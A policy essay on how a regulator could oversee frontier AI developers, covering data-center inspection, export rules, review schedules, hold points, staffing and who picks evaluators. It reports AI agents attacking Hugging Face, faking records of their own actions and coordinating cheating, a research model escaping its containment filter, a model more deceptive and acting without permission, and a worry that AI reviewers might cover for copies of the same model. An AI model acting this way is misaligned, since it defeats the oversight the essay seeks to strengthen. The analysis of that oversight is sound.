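
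A more basic problem is that the same data centers can do different kinds of work. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the linked Fairwater network can move capacity between initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production as needed. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is spent on the model attempting tasks, which may look like serving customers. Heim and colleagues rate classifying workloads as likely to work for large-scale initial training and for inference (the ordinary running of a finished model), but do not make the same claim for reinforcement learning.

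A regulator could instead require some machines to be physically unsuitable for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text a model writes, but not the much larger updates that chips must exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors could check the wiring, and the slow link would also make it harder to copy the weights out. But a developer would have to set those machines aside permanently, which networks like Microsoft's are designed to avoid.

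Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so it can happen almost anywhere. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, points out that many small sites may together match one frontier deployment without any being large enough to detect. Epoch AI generally tracks sites planned for at least 100 megawatts and says smaller ones are harder to find. Officials at the ten largest sites would therefore be well placed to watch big training runs but might miss much of a developer's internal deployment, the stage that worries Bennett most.

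On a shared site, an official looking at a rack can't tell whether OpenAI or Copilot is using it. The operator can, but its records also cover customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and Heim and colleagues would limit the scheme to the few who rent enough chips to matter. An operator that develops AI may also compete with its tenants. If SpaceXAI had to judge what Anthropic is doing on Colossus 1, it would be studying a competitor's work.

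When the operator and the developer are the same company, as at Google, there is no outside record to compare with the developer's own. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies, and those with close partnerships, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower programs and rules to keep the two sides of the business independent. A government inspector would add the most at sites the developer owns, because at a rented site the operator's invoices can already be compared with the developer's records.

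A US agency can't legally post officials at a foreign data center without the host country's consent. But the agency can bargain for access, because the chips come from American companies. Under a 2024 program described by Export Compliance Daily (2024), foreign data centers could get advance approval to buy restricted chips after a review that might require detailed information about their customers and security. The host government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe.

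### From the 2023 executive order to the 2026 export rule

Heim and colleagues built their scheme on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations, and it directed cloud operators to identify foreign customers and report those who trained the most powerful models. It did not require operators to do the same for American customers, which Heim and colleagues wanted to change. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

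The government has since returned to cloud operators, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips they may not buy. An export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been in force since November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to send such chips to a data center if they know it gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP," the sum of the chips' official performance ratings.

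Two parts of the rule deal with problems that any scheme for overseeing developers would face. The limit applies across "linked data centers," which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) summarizes as facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The Fairwater network would fit that description well if it were abroad. The rule also covers whoever the paying customer is working for. A supplier has to find out how the data center screens its clients, and if the data center can't or won't explain, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use until the supplier clears up the doubt.

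Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not make clear whether operators must add together the capacity of separate restricted customers. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's power.

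The rule concerns who uses the chips, and would not reveal whether Anthropic or OpenAI was testing a model safely. But it shows that the government is willing to make suppliers and operators collect information about customers they don't control. A regulator of American developers would need a similar duty to apply to domestic data centers, and Heim and colleagues doubted that the government could impose one without new legislation. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would have BIS require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Tracking chips in the United States as well would leave inspectors with fewer to count.

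### Fifty people or four

A year has 8,760 hours. If each official works about 1,700 of them, staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, and staffing one post at each of ten sites takes about fifty. Putting two officials on every shift, so that they can check each other or cover breaks, would double that. Fifty is a third of the number of resident inspectors the NRC had in 2022, and the NRC does not attempt round-the-clock coverage. Two residents at a plant could cover at most 3,400 hours a year between them, or 39% of the time.

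Round-the-clock posts would add little at a data center either. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard there and suggest using them to make sure nobody tampers with the chips or the monitoring equipment. A large training run takes too long to hide overnight. Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle's computing power at the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025. At 35% efficiency, that many chips would need about eleven days to perform 10^26 operations, so they would complete only about 6% of them in sixteen unwatched hours.

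An eleven-day run could still fit between two monthly visits. An agency therefore needs continuous records from meters and operators, and occasional visits to check that the records match the machines. If two inspectors made four unannounced visits a year to each of ten sites, and each visit took a 40-hour week, they would spend 3,200 hours on site, or about what two people work in a year. Doubling that to allow for travel and reports brings the total to four people instead of fifty.

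A regulator can learn more by testing a data center's guards unannounced than by stationing someone there permanently. The main argument for a permanent post is that a thief needs only minutes, but the operators already keep guards on site.

Temporary posts make sense if the government has ordered a developer to stop work and doesn't trust it to comply. Covering one post around the clock for the 90 days of a final order under the FRONTIER Act takes 2,160 hours, or 1.3 people's work for a year. Because the work falls within three months, the agency would need about five people per site. If the developer's work ran at three sites, the agency would need about fifteen people, whom it could borrow from other duties or train as a reserve.

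### Dividing the work between the site and the office

The best argument for placing overseers at data centers is that large ones are few and hard to hide. Inspectors there also learn how much computing a developer does without learning how it trains its models, so they take fewer secrets with them when they leave. The operator can enforce an order, too. Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a cloud company to cut off a customer's account, since it controls the hardware, and it could do so without the developer's agreement.

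Cutting off the developer's account might also shut down products that millions of people use. To stop one model and leave the rest running, the data center operator would have to know which machines were running it, and it can't know that without seeing the developer's code and data. Even a regulator with full control of the building would need the developer's systems to stop only that model.

The 2026 incidents are a reason to place overseers in developers' offices, or at least to give them access to developers' staff and records. Nobody at a data center would have learned that OpenAI's staff had looked into the June 27 alert and let the test continue. The agent that got into the Medicare portal used very little computing and would have looked like any other job. A data center operator's records also would not have shown what OpenAI chose to reward in training.

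An agency could therefore assign different questions to different staff. Cloud operators would send it regular records of their largest customers' use. A small group of traveling inspectors would check those records against the machines, spending most of their time at data centers that developers own. A dedicated team for each developer would read its internal records, question its staff and ask it to explain any computing that the operators' figures can't account for. Searching for undeclared data centers is a separate job that starts from counts of chips sold.

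The dedicated teams should follow particular developers, but the traveling inspectors should go wherever the chips are. One inspection at Fairwater could cover both OpenAI's and Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic's computing is spread across sites owned by other companies. The inspectors would also spend less time with any one company's staff and have less reason to worry about staying on good terms with them.

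## Review schedules against the speed of model changes

An agency that splits its work between traveling inspectors and a dedicated team for each developer still has to decide how often to conduct reviews. Most laws and proposals schedule reviews by the calendar, but models change faster than those schedules allow for.

### How often regulators look and how often models change

Illinois's 2026 frontier AI law relies on annual audits, and the FRONTIER Act would also have outside auditors visit once a year. ARI would have developers report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, as listed companies file quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would also have four business days after discovering a material change to report it. If staff noticed one on a Thursday, the government might not hear until the following Wednesday.

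Google's proposal ties reviews to model releases instead of a fixed schedule. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit each model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States.

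Developers issue new versions every month or two. Epoch AI's release dates for OpenAI's numbered versions, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, are 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days apart. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in about six months, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days.

Epoch AI also measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, had a median lead of about seven weeks. Some leads ended on differences smaller than the index's margin of error, and counting only the clear changes would lengthen several of them moderately. Seven weeks is therefore a rough measure of how long a model is the most capable one available, which is when a regulator would most want to have examined it, although the model stays in use after it loses the lead.

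Training jobs can be shorter still. A run of 10^26 operations would take about eleven days on the hardware assumed earlier, and reinforcement learning jobs vary widely in length. Developers rarely publish how long their routine jobs last, so the seven-day run in the calculations below is an assumption.

### The chance that a review catches a model

Suppose an agency reviews a developer every R days, and a model or training run lasts L days. If the start date of the model or run is unrelated to the review schedule, the wait until the next review is equally likely to be any length from zero to R days. A review catches the model or run if that wait is no longer than L days, so the chance of catching it is L/R, or 1 if L is greater than R.

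A model that lasts 49 days has a 54% chance (49/91) of overlapping with a quarterly review and a 13% chance (49/365) of overlapping with an annual one. A seven-day run has an 8% chance of overlapping with a quarterly review.

| What lasts this long | Monthly review | Quarterly review | Annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days: the Hugging Face attack | 10% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 7 days: an assumed training run | 23% | 8% | 2% |
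| 28 days: OpenAI's shortest gap between versions | 93% | 31% | 8% |
| 49 days: the median lead | 100% | 54% | 13% |
| 98 days: OpenAI's longest gap between versions | 100% | 100% | 27% |

These figures overstate the chance of a timely review, because the formula assumes that a review takes one day. If it takes D days and has to finish before the model's successor arrives, the chance falls to (L − D)/R. A thirty-day examination each quarter would finish in time for only 19/91, or 21%, of models that last 49 days.

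The formula also assumes that the developer doesn't plan around the inspection dates. A developer that knows them could start a seven-day run the morning after the inspectors leave, and the chance of catching it would be zero. Unannounced visits prevent this. If visits come at random and average one a quarter, the chance is 1 − e^(−L/R), or 42% for the 49-day model and 7% for the seven-day run. These figures are somewhat lower than those for a fixed schedule because random visits sometimes bunch together.

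In another respect, the figures are too harsh. Reviewers who arrive after a run has ended can still read its logs and test its saved checkpoints, so they may learn what happened. But they can't prevent it, and on a quarterly schedule they could be three months late.

Regulators would need to conduct a review every 7.8 days to catch nine out of ten seven-day runs in progress. For a developer, visits that frequent would be little different from having resident regulators.

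### What an annual audit is good for

An annual audit is a poor fit for a model that may change within the year. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the law should regulate the lab rather than the model. Labs produce many models, he writes, and in the future a model's weights might change daily or hourly, or differ for each user. Much of the risk also lies in decisions about internal use, which a review of one model would not cover. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because a benchmark result describes one model at one moment. They want a standards body to certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring.

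If the audit's subject is the lab, L could be several years, and an annual audit would be certain to fall within it. But the lab's processes are changing quickly too. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitoring, changed its training methods and added reviews before each stage of a model's development. An audit from June would have described safeguards the company had largely replaced by September. Auditors would do better to check whether the company notices and fixes its own failures, since that ability should outlast any particular safeguard.

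### Reviews that an event sets off

A law can also start a review when a model crosses a threshold. The regulator could use the 10^26 operations that already define a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act and in ARI's blueprint, since that number is easy to check against a developer's chip-hours. But ARI expects that as algorithms become more efficient, models trained with less compute may match today's best. It wants the regulator to adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, it also noted that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs."

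Capability thresholds avoid that problem, and one of OpenAI's led to action within days in August. OpenAI tests whether a model has "Critical" cyber capability, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 7, reports that the company had concluded the night before, from evaluations only days old, that it could not rule out this capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, as its framework required. An agency that waited for the end of the quarter would have read about this on September 30, weeks after Astra's release.

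A capability threshold works only if somebody runs the right test and reports the result honestly. At present the developer runs the test and reports the result. The test also detects an ability only after the model has it, so the risky part of training may already be over.

OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it is to choose a measure for triggering reviews. Around the start of December, OpenAI suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a capability limit. It would base the limits on other tests and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published, which come from its internal code. The proposal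 leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Hold points and changes approved in advance

A hold point is a step that may not begin until an overseer has agreed to it. Google's thirty-day review would become a hold point once participation was compulsory, but it would come just before release. By then the developer has trained the model, may have used it internally for months, and may be well into developing its successor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28, apparently for a future version of Astra, while still preparing Astra for release.

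Earlier hold points would catch more. An agency could require agreement before the largest reinforcement learning runs, or before employees first use a new model with tools. But each hold point adds delay. A three-day check before a seven-day run makes the job 43% longer. Developers could also dispute what counts as a new run, since they routinely restart from checkpoints and change the tasks partway through. Requiring agreement for every restart would overwhelm the agency with requests, but limiting the rule to new models would miss most of the training.

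Regulators can reduce the number of requests by approving some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that contain AI, because manufacturers often want to retrain the software after the agency has authorized it. In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

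A plan for a frontier model might allow further reinforcement learning up to a set amount of compute, with no new tools or network access and no fall in the scores on agreed safety tests. The weak point of such a plan is that it relies on predicting the effects of changes. Software that looks for tumors in scans has one job, so its maker can define in advance what an improvement is. A general-purpose model can improve at its intended tasks and get worse at something else. This happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to follow GPT-6 Astra within weeks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the new version was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz quotes her in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

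A plan that limited only the amount of training could have let GPT-6.1 Astra through. A plan that also protected test scores would have stopped it, but only because OpenAI already had tests for those two faults.

### Tests on every checkpoint and continuous reading

Automated tests can keep up with any release schedule. An agency could write a set of tests and have the developer run them on every checkpoint, on machines the agency trusts. OpenAI built its own automated evaluations because its models were changing more often, and it combines them with slower studies by experts.

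Such tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model may have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. Developers also tend to write tests after the failures they look for have happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging for Astra, but the test would have been a warning about GPT-5.6 Sol if someone had run it before July.

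A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI now wants its staff to track this during training. Standing tests are still worth having, as long as the agency keeps staff who write new ones and withholds the contents of some tests from the developer.

Continuous reading is the only method that covers what the model does between tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system it introduced after the attack. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in the system. Monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being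 monitored, though the figure varies a lot.

To repeat all of that reading independently, a regulator would presumably need computing on a similar scale at every developer. Receiving each developer's alerts and testing its monitors with planted misbehavior takes much less computing.

The alerts also need someone to act on them. On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used it to question an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. This response was quick by any government standard, but it took several times longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's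 own rule allows for the most severe alerts.

### How OpenAI stopped its runs, and who decided

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026, although AI companies sometimes suggest that they can't stop. Straight after the July attack, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, while smaller training continued under tighter controls. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks."

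The September pause was wider, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume only after checking its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It would not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a fresh run instead. Days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models.

So a developer can stop a large run, keep smaller work going and restart weeks later. This weakens the argument that a regulator's order to halt would be technically unworkable or ruinous. But OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them, so we can't infer how a company would respond to an order it disagreed with. The public learned of the two-week pause on August 18, when it seems to have already ended.

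OpenAI has since tried to make such decisions more formal. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the idea to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behavior.

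A Chinese-language summary on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research and safety heads and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims.

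Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. That rule would not have stopped the September 20 run, because somebody acknowledged the alert. A better rule would pause the run unless a person gave a reason to continue.

Each person with a veto works for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside customers. An internal advisory group may review those judgments, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A law could add a regulator to this process by requiring the developer to send the safety case and the dissent report to the dedicated team, and by giving an official a veto alongside the company's own. The extra delay could be short because the official would read documents the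 company had already written.

That veto would apply before a run starts. ARI's proposed 72-hour order would stop a run already in progress. It would take effect at once, and a court could extend it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If extended, it could keep a run stopped for weeks, but it is too slow to be the first response to an agent that is breaking into a system. The Hugging Face attack took about as long as the FRONTIER Act gives a verifier just to refer a danger.

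The first stop therefore has to come from the developer's staff or software, and regulators should make sure that it works. They could order a drill without warning the on-call staff and time how long the run takes to stop. Regulators would not need to be on site permanently to do this, and a drill would probably have exposed the faulty shutdown in September.

### What a delay costs

Ball argues against slow reviews on economic grounds. He writes that frontier models are extremely expensive to train and that developers recover much of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens that period. He adds that investors are building data centers on the assumption that AI companies can sell to the whole world, and that limiting new models to a small group of approved companies could cause a panic well beyond AI. He disclosed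 that he was about to join OpenAI, which benefits from short reviews, and that he is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes private verification.

Epoch AI puts the median lead at seven weeks, so a one-week delay would take up 14% of the time at the top, and a thirty-day delay 61%. The 61% figure is too high for Google's proposal, because the standards body's testing could overlap with testing the company does anyway. Also, if all developers wait thirty days, their releases all move back equally and each lead lasts as long as before. Developers outside the scheme could gain on them, but a gap of around five months would survive a thirty-day wait. Epoch AI's index suggests a gap of about that size, though with wide margins of error: Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5.2 had in December 2025.

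Ball was also writing about an unusually bad form of delay. The government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model and limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies, and he complained that nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A review with published tests and a deadline would do much less harm than one with neither.

OpenAI complains that it accepted great cost and delays to its research without knowing whether its rivals were taking comparable precautions. It now argues that common standards would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks in 2026, though it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Mowshowitz thinks a company with a clear lead can afford to skip a release. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, he suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top model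 until the end of the year unless somebody caught up.

The harm from a late review is harder to measure in weeks. A developer can recover from a month's delay, but it can't get back stolen model weights or undo an intrusion into somebody else's systems. This is a good reason to accept delay before dangerous steps, but a weaker reason to accept it before release. A thirty-day wait before release has the highest commercial cost and does nothing to prevent incidents like those of 2026, which happened during tests and internal work.

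Ball also thinks developers can only learn what good safeguards look like by releasing models and watching how people use them, and that defenders need access to the strongest models too. Both points concern customers' access to models, so they don't apply to a hold of a few days before a large training run, when no customer is waiting and the chips can do other work.

Any hold needs a rule for what happens when the regulator doesn't answer by the deadline. If silence counts as approval, an overloaded agency will approve runs it had no time to read, while counting silence as refusal will expose developers to the open-ended delays that Ball describes. I would treat silence as approval only for runs within a plan the agency has already accepted, and require the agency to explain any other missed deadline publicly.

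## Whether overseers can have the skills and numbers the work needs

An agency that has to answer a developer within days needs people who can judge whether a safety case is sound. Leicht doubts that the US government has them. His objection combines three shortages that need different remedies. Officials may not know how to test a frontier model. They may know how to test models in general, but not how one developer's systems work or what its staff mean by a particular label. Or they may know both, but there may be too few of them to review all the material.

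The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack helps distinguish these shortages. The investigators already knew how to test models but still had trouble with OpenAI's systems and the amount of reading.

### Three people, six days

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to join them. They and OpenAI agreed to cover seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents concealed anything. These did not include whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR thinks an investigation that also covered such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

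The investigation was originally planned for two days at the end of July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received the full contents of the agents' message board late on the last day. In their first report to OpenAI, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After repeating the check on a larger sample, it estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

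OpenAI had collected the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, it searched instead for the name of the shared folder followed by "zz." The agents began their messages with those letters, apparently because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which would put the messages at the top. This simple search, similar to one the investigators had proposed, produced 1,196 transcripts. When the investigators traced another 100 random messages, they linked 99 to agents in the collection, six of them less firmly.

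Until then they had also thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that organized much of the cheating. They learned only on the third visit that agents had faked some of the records of their own actions.

Avoiding these mistakes required knowing how OpenAI's internal software store worked and how the company logged its test runs. General training in how to test models would not have been enough. The investigators learned these details by asking, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also relied on one researcher to help examine 18.8 million store entries outside their own dataset.

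### The reading load

The message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The table estimates how long one person would take to read the main records, assuming that four tokens make about three words.

| Material | Amount | Assumed pace | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | 70,000 | One minute each | About 1,170 |
| Agents' transcripts | 1,300, at a million tokens each | 250 words a minute | About 65,000 |
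| Reports by the investigators' AI tools | 1,000 pages | Two minutes a page | About 33 |

Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, enough to read about 12% of the board at a minute per message if they did nothing else. Even that pace is optimistic, since the investigators found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

The transcripts were a far bigger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens. Even at a low guess of one million each, an official working 1,700 hours a year would need 38 years to read them all. Hiring more people can't solve this, because a team of 50 would still take nine months, and the developer would have replaced the models involved by then.

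The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI raised the agents' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens of text a minute, enough to process 1.3 billion tokens in just over three minutes. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site, which OpenAI provided free. An agency that wanted to work this way would have to budget for computing as well as salaries, or accept free computing from the company it was investigating.

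Even the AI agents' summaries were too long to read properly, at well over 1,000 pages. One person would have needed nearly a quarter of the team's time on site to read them. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full collection for particular kinds of behavior, and for three of those searches they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

### Whether to trust the AI readers

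The investigators had serious doubts about their AI agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change an innocent description. The AI agent that summarized this did not make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

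About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators could not rule out that their own AI agents were covering for copies of the same model. They didn't catch their agents lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but also that nobody could have done the investigation in six days without AI.

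If overseers have to use such tools, they need ways to measure how often the tools are wrong. Random sampling can catch ordinary mistakes. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 700 mistakes in 70,000 items. The check takes five hours at a minute an item, or 50 hours if each item needs ten minutes of context. Sampling would probably miss mistakes that are crucial but rare, though. If the AI reader misdescribed only a dozen of the 70,000 messages, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including any.

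Planted examples are better for finding what a tool misses. The investigators' search for faked records found 96 transcripts but missed others, including some by the agent that had founded the message board. An overseer could add 50 transcripts containing known fakes and count how many the search missed, though the result would apply only to fakes like the planted ones.

Using a different company's model as a second reader would make collusion less likely, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to agree to send its raw transcripts to Anthropic. An agency could instead run a model with published weights on computers it controls, though that model would probably be a weaker reader.

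### How many officials, and for which tests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing arrangements in industries such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. It found that public bodies do more of the work where the risks are uncertain and could fall on outsiders, checking is expensive, auditors see sensitive information, and there are only a few firms. Private auditors do most of the work where there is a lot to check and the dangers are familiar, as with radio equipment.

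On this basis, Stein and colleagues would have officials or government-appointed experts run tests for critical dangers when those tests need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could check a developer's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. The government would accredit these auditors and penalize bad work.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States may need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people collecting evidence on a single threat. Many of the staff would need technical training. At the FDA, which examines complex products directly, more than 70% of the staff on auditing teams are technical specialists.

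These estimates are rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They scaled other agencies' staffing to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion, but an industry's revenue does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs. They also studied who audits each industry without measuring how well the audits work, so a large nuclear inspectorate does not prove that AI needs one.

The number of testers an agency needs depends a lot on whether they can move between developers. Suppose an agency watches five developers for four kinds of danger and assigns twelve testers to each danger at each developer. It needs 240 testers. If one team of twelve for each danger moves between all five developers, it needs 48. Adding a permanent group of six at each developer, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would bring the total to 78.

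But the smaller agency would be short of time. If each developer releases a new model roughly every six weeks, the traveling testers would have about eight days for each one. They could finish in that time only if the permanent group had already arranged access and knew which earlier results to distrust.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Leicht would avoid most of this recruitment by using groups like METR, which already have the skills and know the developers' staff. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point about skill, since it's hard to imagine newly hired officials doing better in six days.

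*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under most current proposals for such arrangements, the developer selects and pays the organization that certifies it. A strict verifier would therefore risk losing business to a lenient one. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they assess a developer's risks. But insurers would also need people who can test models, and they would have little reason to worry about failures that rarely lead to claims, such as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

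California has adopted a cautious version of private verification. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so no developer has to hire a verifier. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set criteria for independent verification organizations, including whether they have enough technical staff. The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

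An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers who met a verifier's standards from some lawsuits. The signed version only makes an audit relevant evidence in a case about harm. This gives developers less reason to seek out a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

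California could later require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether it should, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have also backed a statement calling for independent evaluation. If they all act on it, they will hire from the same small pool of people.

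Two academic proposals rely on competition between verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorized private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Gillian Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets is stricter because it would require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

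Both proposals move the testing skill out of government, but the government still needs some of it to license the verifiers. An agency that can't test a model can't easily tell a lenient verifier from a good one until something goes wrong. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to have access to the auditors' information as well as the developers'. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, where auditors kept what they knew to themselves. Officials could repeat a sample of each verifier's tests, which would take a much smaller staff than doing them all.

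METR's experience suggests that the power to choose the evaluator matters more than the payment. METR takes no fees from developers, but it still worried about discouraging them from inviting evaluators in. A government could choose the evaluator itself and recover the cost through a levy on developers. Stein and colleagues call such evaluators publicly appointed auditors. They have an incentive to do good work so that the government will appoint them again, though public tendering is slow.

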